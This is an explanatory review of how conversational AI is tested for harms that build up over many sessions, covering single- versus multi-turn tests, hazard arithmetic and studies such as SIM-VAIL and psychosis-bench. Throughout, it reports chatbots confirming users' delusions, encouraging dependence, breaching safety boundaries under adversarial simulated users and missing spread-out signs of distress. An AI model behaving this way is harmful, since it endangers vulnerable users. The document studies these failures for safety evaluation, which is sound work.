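# Evaluating conversational AI for harms that accumulate across many sessions

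## What is a harm that accumulates across sessions?

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Almost all chatbots today use a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use chatbots for work, advice and company, and some talk to the same one every day for months. Before releasing a chatbot, developers test how it handles dangerous subjects such as suicide. Most of these tests score a single reply or a single conversation with a new user. Researchers in psychiatry and computer science have begun to ask whether such tests can detect harm that builds up slowly over many conversations with one person.

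Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, describe a hypothetical student who uses a chatbot as a daily companion. Nothing the chatbot writes would fail a safety check, but after some months the student relies on it for comfort and makes choices differently, in ways that should worry us. The example is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how a safety test could entirely miss a harm that comes from the sequence of replies rather than from any single one.

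Ibrahim and colleagues use the term "interaction harms" for this kind of harm, which lies in the effect on the user rather than in objectionable output. One slightly slanted answer about a job applicant matters little, but a manager who reads hundreds of them may start to hire differently. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that existing tests assess a system at a single point in time, ignore differences in users' background, expertise and state of mind, and measure what a system can do, which is a poor guide to how it affects people.

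### How developers test a chatbot

A *turn* is one message from the user together with the chatbot's reply. A *session* is one uninterrupted conversation between a person and a chatbot. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use the word the same way in *Long-term Measurements*. A session can have two turns or two hundred. Someone who closes the app at midnight and opens it again after breakfast starts a new session.

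A *single-conversation test* scores one reply, or one conversation that starts with no earlier history. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described the simplest version in a 2025 post on its users' wellbeing. Testers send one message about a topic such as self-harm, "without any prior conversation or context", and grade the answer. In longer tests, the user's messages usually come from a *simulated user*, a language model instructed to play a person with a given profile. A *judge model*, another language model, then scores the chatbot's replies against a rubric. In Anthropic's audits for flattery and for encouragement of delusions, one Claude model acts out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges, a second model grades the transcript, and people spot-check the grades.

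Short and long versions of a test can give very different results. In September 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the testing report that accompanies the new model. Testers sent single risky messages about suicide and self-harm to the bare model, without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, and 99.30% of the replies were harmless. In whole conversations with a simulated user, the bare model behaved appropriately throughout in only 60%, give or take 14 points. With the website's instructions, the figures were 100% for single messages and 94% for conversations. The gap does not prove that the model got worse as the conversations went on, because one poor turn is enough to fail a conversation and the two tests apply different standards. Neither test simulates a user who returns for another conversation the next day.

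*Cross-session memory* is a feature that stores facts or summaries from earlier sessions and supplies them to the chatbot in later ones. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who mentions liking Thai food; ChatGPT may take that into account when the user later asks what to have for lunch. At first, ChatGPT saved such notes only during a conversation, and usually after a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats and selects what to keep. A test that starts with a blank history therefore doesn't reproduce the situation of a regular user who has memory switched on.

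The alternative is a *longitudinal evaluation*, which follows the same user, real or simulated, over many sessions. Developers have taken a step in that direction. In 2026 OpenAI described updates that help ChatGPT to recognise harmful intent when the signs emerge gradually, whether within one conversation or across several. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals the user's intention. OpenAI also ran these tests with a safeguard that pools warning signs from separate conversations. These measures help the chatbot to notice a person who is already in danger, or dangerous, but even a better detector would not show whether months of use helped to bring the person to that point.

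### Acute, repeated and cumulative harm

Harm that appears after months of use did not necessarily build up over those months. The four terms below distinguish the possibilities, and their examples are invented.

An *acute harm* is one that a single exchange or session can cause, whatever came before. For example, a chatbot gives a suicidal first-time user details of a method, and he acts on them that night. A *repeated risk* is a chance of acute harm that stays the same from session to session. A chatbot that misses one cry for help in a thousand is no more likely to miss the next one from a long-term user than from a new one, but it has had many more chances to miss one from the long-term user.

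*Cumulative harm* is harm whose size or likelihood depends on the history of exposure. For example, someone who spends every evening with a chatbot may turn down invitations until people stop inviting them. *Sensitization* is a form of cumulative harm in which each exposure or episode makes the person react more strongly to the next. A man whose delusion took weeks of conversation to form might fall back into it a year later after one evening. The idea comes from psychiatry, as does the related kindling hypothesis, which holds that early episodes of an illness need strong triggers and later ones need weak triggers or none. Applying sensitization to chatbots is also a hypothesis. Users might instead show the opposite effect, *habituation*, in which praise that thrilled them in the first week bores them by the tenth.

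Counting harmed users does not distinguish repeated risk, cumulative harm and sensitization. If the risk is merely repeated, heavy users will suffer more harm than light users even though nothing about them has changed. To show cumulative harm, a researcher has to show that the next session is more dangerous for a person with a long history than it would be for the same person without one. To show sensitization, the researcher must also show that the same exposure produces a larger reaction late than early. Losing friends at the same rate each month would be cumulative harm without sensitization. Researchers also have to rule out *selection*, because people who are already lonely or ill may use chatbots more, which would make heavy users look worse off even if the chatbots had no effect on them.

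### Change in the chatbot and change in the person

Earlier conversation can contribute to harm in two ways. One is by changing how the chatbot behaves. A language model composes each reply from its *context*, meaning the conversation so far and any instructions or memories the system supplies, and its behaviour can shift as that context grows. A model that gently questions a user's grand theory in the second turn may praise it by the eightieth. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin et al., 2026), a viewpoint article by psychiatrists and other researchers, points out that OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations.

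Harm can also accumulate in the person. The chatbot might write to the student in month five exactly as it did in week one, and the student would still have changed. Morrin and colleagues list harms that can develop while nothing overtly unsafe appears in the text: compulsive use, broken sleep, withdrawal from other people, and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot. Tests with simulated users are poorly suited to finding these harms, because a simulated user has no sleep or friendships to disrupt and a judge model has only the transcript to assess. A tester could find the chatbot's conduct flawless across a year's worth of simulated sessions without learning how a year of use would affect a person.

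Transcripts from real people would not be enough either. Two users can write much the same thing while one is agitated and rigid and the other is settled. Morrin and colleagues add, from clinical experience, that the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least. Mitchell and colleagues similarly warn that a user who never mentions a symptom may still have it. Both groups conclude that researchers must measure the person as well. After each conversation, Morrin and colleagues would ask participants how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how stirred up they are and how strongly they want to continue. They would then find out how the participants slept. Others measure over longer intervals. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) uses two surveys of Character.AI users, about a year apart.

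Measuring effects on people is slow and expensive, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing for patterns in a chatbot's replies that experiments with human participants have already linked to particular effects. A short test could then replace a long study, but only for patterns that have been studied in this way, and only as long as the link holds for new models and new users.

### Which long-term effects have researchers proposed?

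Mitchell and colleagues are computer scientists who want their field to measure how users change over time. They sort the proposed effects into four groups. *Socio-affective* effects concern feelings and relationships, *cognitive* effects concern thinking and skill, *epistemic* effects concern beliefs and values, and *clinical* effects concern mental illness and addictive use. They also give a reason for classing each of ten effects as long-term.

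| Group | Effect | Why time matters, according to Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Emotional attachment to the chatbot | The bond strengthens as the chatbot recalls past conversations |
| Socio-affective | Dependence that crowds out human relationships | Social habits shift only under sustained use |
| Cognitive | Loss of skills that the user hands over | Skills fade through lack of practice, which no one session reveals |
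| Cognitive | Too much trust in the chatbot's answers | Judgement of its reliability drifts as use becomes habitual |
| Epistemic | Reinforcement of delusions | Risk rises with accumulated context, while brief exchanges on the same content stay safe |
| Epistemic | Convergence of political or moral views | Small shifts compound over many sessions |
| Epistemic | Persuasion spread thinly over sessions | The pressure in any one session is too slight to detect |
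| Epistemic | Drift in values and goals | The change is visible only over long periods of a person's development |
| Clinical | New or worsening mental illness | Onset and escalation are legible only along a trajectory |
| Clinical | Compulsive use | The rate and degree of use climb |

Researchers have studied the socio-affective group most, though still not much. Mitchell and colleagues say that long-term risks are "often documented" in this group, and the five studies with recruited participants that they describe all measured socio-affective outcomes, such as loneliness, intimacy, dependence on the chatbot and satisfaction with human relationships. The longest ran for twelve weeks. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found only a limited number of exploratory studies that had followed the social effects of chatbots over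 time.

The right-hand column of the table consists more of arguments than of findings, and some entries have little evidence behind them. For persuasion over many sessions, Mitchell and colleagues list only one work, by Akbulut and colleagues, which they cite elsewhere as an example of research on manipulation within a session. The entry on lost skills draws partly on a study of satellite navigation. The entry on delusions concerns accumulated context, which could build up in one very long session as well as in fifty short ones, so it belongs at least partly under change in the chatbot. Their definition is also broad, covering any impact that becomes more pronounced, or only appears, as the interaction continues. Read loosely, it would include a risk that merely repeats, since the total harm from that risk also grows over time.

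In their thought experiment for the clinical group, a user gives ten signs of depressive thinking. If all ten come in one conversation, the user may simply be curious about the subject or exploring it. If they come one a week for ten weeks, they may point to a more dangerous pattern, although the amount of text is about the same. This ranking is debatable, because ten such remarks in a single night may themselves be an emergency, but the elapsed time is clinically informative either way. A chatbot that gauges time by the amount of text, or a judge model that reads a transcript without dates, will miss that information.

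### End points and trajectories

Morrin and colleagues argue that risk often develops gradually, with no single tipping point, whereas the usual tests grade only the end point. They compare this to an alcohol programme that reaches only people who are already visibly jaundiced. For example, two conversations about a supposed conspiracy might end with the same sensible reply and helpline number, even though the chatbot questioned the belief from the beginning in one and agreed with it for thirty turns in the other. A grader who looks only at the last message will give both the same mark.

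Morrin and colleagues would have testers score the whole dialogue and report, turn by turn, when the chatbot first confirms a false belief, whether it repairs a contradiction or lets it pass, and how early it offers help and whether it keeps doing so. Testers could also borrow survival analysis from medicine to estimate how many turns usually pass before the first warning sign. Many of these dialogues would, for practical reasons, be only five turns or somewhat longer, and the researchers want testers to calibrate them against long, clinically realistic ones.

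The harms that prompted the article develop over days or weeks, but each dialogue that the judge model scores may be a single session. Turn-by-turn scoring would expose a chatbot that drifts, but it would not by itself detect the harm to the student, whose chatbot never drifts. Other parts of the programme come closer to detecting such harm, above all the plan for clinicians to report suspected cases and for patients to donate transcripts that researchers could link to health records. Morrin and colleagues want this because the debate has anecdotes but needs denominators, that is, some idea of how many people use chatbots in the same way and come to no harm.

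They would keep the older end-point checks, which they write "remain essential for acute hazards". When a person in crisis asks once for a lethal method, the next reply may decide the outcome, and the earlier conversation does little to help testers judge that reply. A trajectory score could even do damage here if testers averaged it, because ninety-nine careful replies would almost hide a single dangerous one.

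## When can a single-conversation test detect such a harm?

A single-conversation test can in principle measure a risk that stays the same from session to session. Suppose that a chatbot has a chance *p* of causing a serious harm in each session. If the sessions are independent, a user gets through *n* of them unharmed with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A tester who knows *p* from first sessions can therefore calculate the risk to someone who uses the chatbot for several years without simulating any later sessions.

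Researchers already do a similar calculation for whole services. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses 9,000 replies to 90 prompts to estimate how often a model fails, then multiplies that rate by a service's expected number of queries. If one reply in 10,000 fails, a million queries produce about a hundred failures. This works if the failure rate stays constant, but it doesn't detect a rate that rises as a user's history grows.

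### When the risk grows with each session

The *hazard* is the chance that an event happens in the next session, provided the user reaches that session. It stays constant for a repeated risk but can rise when harm is cumulative. In the invented example below, the hazard starts at 1 in 100,000 and the user has 300 sessions, roughly a year of near-daily use.

| Change in hazard per session | Hazard in session 1 | Hazard in session 300 | Chance of harm over 300 sessions |
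|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 0.1% |
| Stays the same | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% |
| Rises by 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,100 | 1.9% |

A test of first sessions gives the same result in all three cases. Testing more first sessions would make the figure of 1 in 100,000 more precise but would not narrow the twentyfold range in risk over the year. Habituation might produce the falling hazard, so a short test can overstate long-term risk as well as understate it.

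A fairly patient tester could also miss growth of 1% per session, because the hazard takes 70 sessions to double. After 100 sessions, the total risk is 0.17% with the rising hazard and 0.10% with the constant one. With the rising hazard, half of the year's risk falls in about the last 65 sessions. These figures are arithmetic, not evidence that any real chatbot has a rising hazard. They do show that a tester needs at least one measurement from late in a user's history to find out whether the hazard rises.

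### How many clean tests are enough?

Even the first-session hazard is hard to measure when failures are this rare. If a tester runs *N* independent conversations and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, with 95% confidence. This is because a failure rate of *p* produces no failures with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which drops to 5% when *N* times *p* is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons reporting operations without a single complication.

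By this rule, a tester needs 300,000 clean conversations to show that the hazard is no higher than 1 in 100,000. A thousand clean conversations are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000. If that rate stayed constant, 59% of users would come to harm within 300 sessions. The true figure is probably far lower, but the test alone cannot rule out 59%.

The rule also assumes that the tested conversations resemble real ones. If one user in a hundred faces a hazard of 1 in 1,000 and everyone else faces none, the average is still 1 in 100,000. But a tester who simulated only typical users would never see a failure, however many tests they ran.

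Judge models add their own errors. If the judge recognises only half of the failures, the upper limit doubles to 6/*N*. If it wrongly flags one safe conversation in a hundred and the hazard is 1 in 100,000, people will have to sort through about a thousand false alarms for every real failure. These error rates are hypothetical, but real judges are far from perfect. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to spot chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, and the judge agreed with human annotators 77.9% of the time.

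For a repeated risk, forecasting can partly make up for a shortage of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each query is to produce a dangerous reply. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries increases, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the number of queries they had tested. However, their method extrapolates only to more queries, not to a longer history with one person.

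Drug regulators deal with both rare harms and late ones, and they do not expect short trials to detect the late ones. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs taken for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. According to the guideline, most adverse events first occur, and are most frequent, in the first few months of treatment, which gives some support to short tests. But some may become more common or more severe with time, or appear only after six months. The guideline therefore recommends treating 300 to 600 patients for six months and about 100 for a year.

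If none of those 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the regulator can be reasonably sure only that the one-year incidence is no more than 3%. This limit comes from the 3/*N* rule and would not exclude the 1.9% in the example above. The guideline calls for a larger or longer study where there is a specific reason to fear late harm, such as results in animals or experience with a related drug.

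### Do short scores predict longer ones?

The most direct evidence comes from *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), which ranks models on both single replies and conversations of several turns. The two rankings correlate at 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. A model that does well on single messages therefore tends to do well in conversation, but there are large exceptions. DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third place to eighth, and GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first. Some of these changes may be due to differences in the test material, because the single messages cover domains of risk, such as meeting strangers offline, while the researchers organised the conversations by mechanism.

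The short test can also fail to distinguish between models when they all score near the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives suicide and self-harm scores for five models without the website's instructions. All five scored between 98.8% and 99.7% on single messages and between 54% and 69% in conversations. Their order was almost reversed in conversations, with Claude Mythos 5 falling from first to last. The reversal could be chance, since the conversation scores have margins of 9 to 14 points. Still, single-message scores within one percentage point of each other are of little use for predicting which model will do better in conversation.

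A test that uses only opening messages cannot detect some failures. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which the first violation comes after the first reply. A test of opening replies would have passed all of them. The researchers selected these conversations for this pattern, so they don't show how common it is.

*CompanionSafe* (2026) has a better design for measuring growth. A simulated user puts pressure on a companion chatbot, which isn't told the test's purpose. The researchers generate 1,300 fresh dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns) and compare the share that are unsafe. That share would rise with length even if the hazard, meaning the chance of an unsafe reply at each turn, were constant, because longer dialogues give the chatbot more chances to fail. With a constant hazard of 5%, the four shares would be about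 5%, 14%, 23% and 30%. Only a steeper rise than a constant hazard would produce would point to a growing hazard.

Scoring each reply separately avoids the difficulty. Salmani and Lewis (2026) did this in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* and found a steep decline over a hundred turns with a hostile user. Separate scoring may also lose less information than expected. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), the average score for individual exchanges closely tracked the score for the whole conversation. But those exchanges came from conversations already under way, so the result does not support tests that start with no prior conversation.

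### Starting the test late

A defender of short tests can reply that testers can measure a late hazard without waiting a year. They can give the chatbot a *preloaded history*, meaning earlier conversation that it treats as its own, or simulate a user who is already in a late stage, and then score the next reply. This would also take far fewer tests. In the rising case above, the hazard in session 300 is 1 in 5,100, so about 15,000 tests would have a 95% chance of including a failure, compared with 300,000 tests from a blank start.

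Preloading also ensures that the test includes the relevant users, who may be rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania, according to The Decoder. A tester who picked users at random would need about 1,400 to expect to find one of them.

A single-conversation test can measure the chatbot's own behaviour well if the tester reproduces the whole context, including any memories. The model stays the same between sessions unless the developer updates it, so the chatbot is as likely to give a bad reply in the test as it would be after months of real use. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues that tests with single prompts cannot detect cumulative psychotic deterioration. This is true of prompts with no history, but a prompt that contains the full history can at least show how the chatbot treats someone who has already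 deteriorated.

Two groups have tested models on real conversations, and in both cases the added history affected the results. Anthropic had newer Claude models continue conversations in which users had described mental health struggles to older ones. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 91% of the time. On single messages, the two had differed by only 1.4 points. Moore and colleagues used the transcripts of 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases, and in 41.1% when the researchers included 350 more of the earlier messages.

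Neither test measures how often users get into such a conversation. Anthropic says its test shows whether a newer model can recover from an older one's mistakes, not how likely the newer model is to respond well from the start. In their test, Moore and colleagues score each new reply, then discard it and take the next message from the original transcript. So even if a model's reply to the tenth message would have talked the user out of a delusion, the twentieth message still comes from a deluded user.

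The results also depend on which histories are tested. Moore and colleagues picked passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. Delusional behaviour appeared in 86.2% of the original replies, most of which came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, the figure was 50.3%. They had expected a drop, because a passage chosen for a bad reply will often get a better one on a second try. Rates from hand-picked histories are useful for comparing models, but they do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs among users in general.

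Another invented example shows why it matters how many users reach a late-stage crisis. Chatbot A mishandles 2% of conversations with users at that stage, and 1 user in 1,000 reaches it. Chatbot B mishandles only 1%, but 5 users in 1,000 reach that stage because B is more absorbing and keeps them from their friends. If each of these users has one such conversation, A fails 2 users in every 100,000 and B fails 5, yet the late-stage test would rank B as safer.

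OpenAI's 0.07% comes to about 560,000 people in crisis a week, but we cannot tell from that figure how many of them are in crisis because of ChatGPT, since people already in crisis may also turn to it.

Single-conversation tests could also cover the whole path to harm if testers divided it into stages. A tester might describe a new user, an isolated user and a user convinced of a special mission, measure the chance of moving from each stage to the next, and multiply these probabilities. This would estimate the risk over a year from short tests, provided that each description contained everything about the past that affects the future. The context meets that condition for the chatbot, but a tester would have to know which facts about the person to include. The tester would also need to know how a real person in that state would react to the next reply, which a simulated user can only approximate.

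### What a transcript leaves out

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking three questions about any study that reports no harm, namely how many patients it followed, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked. Testing more conversations and longer histories addresses the first two questions, but a transcript is still not a thorough way to look for harm to a person.

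A transcript gives little evidence of how a user sleeps. If messages are timestamped, several sent around four in the morning are a reason for concern, but the user may work nights, and someone who stops typing at midnight may lie awake until dawn. Withdrawal from other people is even harder to detect, because a user might mention an argument with a sister, but few people mention that they didn't call a friend.

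Certainty of belief can be hard to judge from a conversation, even though people write about what they believe, because a user who writes that he has been chosen to save the world may be drafting a novel. Some researchers train models to estimate a person's score on a psychological scale from their writing. Mitchell and colleagues regard such estimates as weak approximations that hold only in particular contexts, and warn that they may not measure what they are meant to.

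Harm can also come from omission. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who relies on an empathetic chatbot for mental health support and so puts off seeing a professional. Every reply may be kind and sensible, and some may recommend a doctor. The harm is the months without treatment, which evaluators can detect only by comparing the user's medical history with what would probably have happened otherwise.

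A judge model can catch some omissions if its rubric covers them. Moore and colleagues scored chatbots on both encouraging and discouraging harm, and found that those that encouraged it less did not reliably discourage it more. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, showed far less delusional behaviour than the original chatbots, so a test that counted only bad statements would have rated it among the best. But it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, against 25.0% for the originals.

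Refusals raise a similar problem. Many tests count it as a success when a chatbot ends a dangerous conversation, but the transcript stops there and doesn't show what the person did next. Morrin and colleagues point to research on crisis lines, where callers often improve during supported contact and an unplanned disconnection can interrupt that improvement. They accept that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

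## Do chatbots become less safe within one long conversation?

Although a transcript reveals little about the user's life, it contains everything the chatbot wrote, so testers can score each reply and see whether the chatbot behaves worse later in a conversation than at the start. In most of these tests it does, but some recent models show little decline.

The cause of the decline is harder to establish than the decline itself. A chatbot may become less reliable as its context grows. But in most of these tests the simulated user also sends more alarming messages towards the end, so even a chatbot that reacted only to the latest message would score worse late in the conversation.

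### How SIM-VAIL scores a conversation

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* introduces SIM-VAIL, an audit that follows a chatbot turn by turn. *Nature Medicine* published the paper in August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. The researchers suspected that replies that suit most people can harm someone with a particular illness. For example, reassurance calms most worried people, but a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may need more of it each time.

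The test used a language model to play users with 30 different profiles. Each profile combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a belief or help with a risky plan. The model played each profile in three conversations with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns, or sooner if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed. The median length was eight turns.

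A judge model scored each exchange from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions of risk, including going along with delusions, encouraging dependence and responding badly to talk of self-harm. The main results use the broadest dimension, "concerning behaviour". The judge saw each exchange on its own, so later exchanges did not get worse scores merely because of earlier ones.

Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. Their ratings correlated modestly with the judge's (0.49), but two doctors who rated the same exchange agreed even less (0.41). The judge is therefore about as reliable as one more doctor, and doctors differ a lot over what counts as a concerning reply. None of the ten who stated a specialty was a psychiatrist. The doctors found the simulated users believable and called only 1% of their messages clearly artificial.

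### Rising scores, with exceptions

Across all conversations, concerning behaviour increased with the turn number. It rose faster for users with mania or psychosis than for the other three groups. The rise came earliest when users wanted to depend on the chatbot or glorified their condition. The researchers also simulated healthy adults with the same six aims, and the chatbots behaved better with them.

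The chatbots' scores differed widely. Grok 4 had the highest, and therefore worst, scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest score possible, which leaves little room for it to have become less safe over the conversation. Claude models also played the user and the judge, so the researchers repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, which was still better than the 3.02 that GPT-5, the runner-up, scored in the original test. Newer models generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

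An average can hide very different conversations, so the researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort all 810 by the path of their scores. It produced four types:

- In *low-risk* conversations, the scores hardly rose.
- In *gradual escalation*, they climbed over several turns.
- In *early escalation*, they jumped after the first turn and stayed high.
- In *recovery*, they rose and then fell again.

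The four types overlap, scoring only 0.32 on a standard measure of how distinct groups are, where 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. Still, the recoveries show that a chatbot can correct its course within ten turns, even when the user is trying to make it fail.

Stopping conversations early could have hidden more recoveries. An anonymous reviewer raised this in the journal's *Peer Review File* because the researchers had filled in the missing turns by repeating the last score, which was often bad. In response, the researchers continued the shortened conversations to ten turns. The average score for a whole conversation rose by 0.23 points, or 5.4%, and 83.5% of conversations stayed in the same group, so early stopping had not exaggerated the overall risk.

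### Does one bad reply lead to another?

The reviewer also pointed out that rising scores do not prove that user and chatbot influence each other, because the chatbot might get worse whatever the user wrote. The researchers therefore went back to about 500 conversations, found the first reply in each that scored 7 or more, and ran two experiments.

In one experiment, they replaced the bad reply with a safer version. The chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower, meaning safer, than in a copy of the conversation that kept the bad reply. By the fifth reply after the change, the gap was 0.42 points, though the apparent narrowing could be chance. A bad reply therefore makes later replies somewhat worse. The two versions were identical up to that reply, so this is good evidence of a cumulative effect within a conversation.

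In the other experiment, the researchers left the chatbot's earlier replies alone, softened the user message just before the bad reply, and had the chatbot answer again. The improvement, relative to the variation between conversations, was about four times as large as in the first experiment. The comparison is slightly uneven because the softened message came immediately before the reply that the judge scored. But it suggests that the chatbots were responding mainly to what the user had just written and only partly to the earlier conversation.

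### How much depends on the simulated user?

The simulated users in SIM-VAIL had instructions to steer the chatbot towards a failure while staying in character, so the rise in scores partly reflects their persistence. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the user's tactics matter.

GPT-5.2 played 50 virtual patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. A judge model ended each conversation at the first breach of a boundary, such as promising that the patient would definitely be fine, acting as a therapist or approving of self-harm. In one version, the patient followed a plan that began with everyday troubles and became more demanding, regardless of the chatbot's replies. In the other, the patient looked for a weak point in each reply and tried to exploit it.

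The chatbots breached a boundary about equally often in both versions, in 87.3% of conversations with the fixed plan and 88% with the adaptive patient. But breaches came earlier with the adaptive patient, at turn 4.64 on average, compared with turn 9.21 with the fixed plan. About half of all breaches were promises of certainty, while approval of self-harm was rare.

If the hazard had been the same at every turn, overall rates of 87% or 88% would put the average breach at about turn 7. Breaches came later with the fixed plan, which suggests that the hazard rose as the plan became more demanding. They came earlier with the adaptive patient, so the hazard was probably highest near the start, although a mixture of easy and difficult patients could also produce this early cluster, since the chatbots would fail with the difficult ones first. The same three chatbots produced these opposite patterns,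 which suggests that the timing depended more on the patient's tactics than on the number of turns. Every conversation stopped at the first breach, so the results can't show whether the chatbot would have recovered.

In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with the same pre-written user messages. Their test, psychosis-bench, consists of 16 scripts of 12 turns each, written by a clinician. The user starts out lonely or curious, then begins to see hidden patterns, becomes convinced of them and finally asks for help acting on the delusion. A judge model scored how far each reply confirmed the delusion, from 0 for challenging it to 2 for agreeing with it or elaborating on it.

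The average was 0.91. The models suggested professional or social support in 37% of the replies where it would have been appropriate, and in 51 of the 128 conversations they never did. They suggested it less often when the user disguised the delusion and the harmful request as ordinary questions, averaging 1.55 times per conversation out of a possible six, compared with 2.89 when the user was open.

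The scripts get more alarming by design, so they cannot separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of the user's condition. They can show how different chatbots handle the same decline. Au Yeung and colleagues plotted the scores by turn for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude challenged the delusion early and kept suggesting help, while Gemini kept confirming it and seldom suggested help, even in the last turn. In one script, a user falls in love with the chatbot and wants to join it in its world. One of the better models became more protective as the danger grew. It began by gently explaining that it was an AI, and by the twelfth turn it was flatly refusing the user's request and urging an emergency call.

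In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) used simulated users told to imitate particular people rather than provoke a failure. GPT-5-nano played each user in 34-turn conversations, guided by five of the imitated person's old Reddit posts. One group of these people had posted often in forums about paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. The comparison group had posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering. A classifier then rated, from 0 to 1, how closely the language resembled posts from the first set of forums.

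The rating rose by about 0.02 per turn in the first group, whether the chatbot was GPT-5 or a small Llama or Qwen model, and fell by slightly more than 0.01 per turn in the comparison group. These directions were the same in conversations of 20 and 50 turns. So a long conversation did not produce delusional language in everyone. When the researchers gave the chatbot the user's current rating before each reply, the rating fell by nearly 0.02 per turn, even in the first group.

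This classifier measures language rather than safety, so a chatbot that gave good advice about feelings of unreality might still use many of the same words as the forums. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that two language models talking to each other may drift in ways that a person would not. The experiment shows that how the chatbot replies can change the direction of such a conversation, but it doesn't show that a real user's beliefs would change with it.

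The largest decline was in Salmani and Lewis's test of three small open models with a hostile simulated user. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% by the fifty-first reply.

### What happens if the user does not escalate?

A tester can isolate the effect of length by moving the same message to a later point in the conversation. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports that Kalinich and colleagues did this with real psychotherapy transcripts. They inserted statements with or without suicidal thoughts after 0 to 200 turns. The later a suicidal statement appeared, the less reliably the models flagged it. Nobody was pushing the models towards a failure, so this result supports a real effect of the preceding conversation.

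Peart and colleagues' own experiment keeps the conversation at 21 turns and varies when the user reveals distress. They wrote the scripts with three community mental health support workers. The user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with what is in the kitchen, and also drops five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each hint is meant to fall short of a crisis on its own. In the depression script, for example, the user mentions poor sleep, a loss of appetite and withdrawal from other people. The user either drops all five hints in the last message or drops one every five turns, with the fifth in the last message.

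A judge model compared the chatbot's last reply with the response the support workers expected. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026. Some of the conversations had no hints.

| Model | Met the standard with all hints in one message | Met the standard with hints spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
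| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response in both versions. Only one worker, in one scenario, thought a milder reply would do when the hints were scattered. GPT-5.5 at least suggested support in 71% of the conversations with scattered hints, but in most scenarios the workers wanted a firmer instruction or wanted the chatbot to deal with the danger before the task.

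Most of the models answered the last hint almost as if it stood alone, even though all five hints were still in their context. This failure differs from wearing down because the user never pushes. The scoring may exaggerate the problem because the judge read only the last exchange. A chatbot that had urged the user to see a doctor at turn 16 got no credit unless it did so again at turn 21. All the conversations were equally long, so the gap shows the effect of spreading the hints out, not of length.

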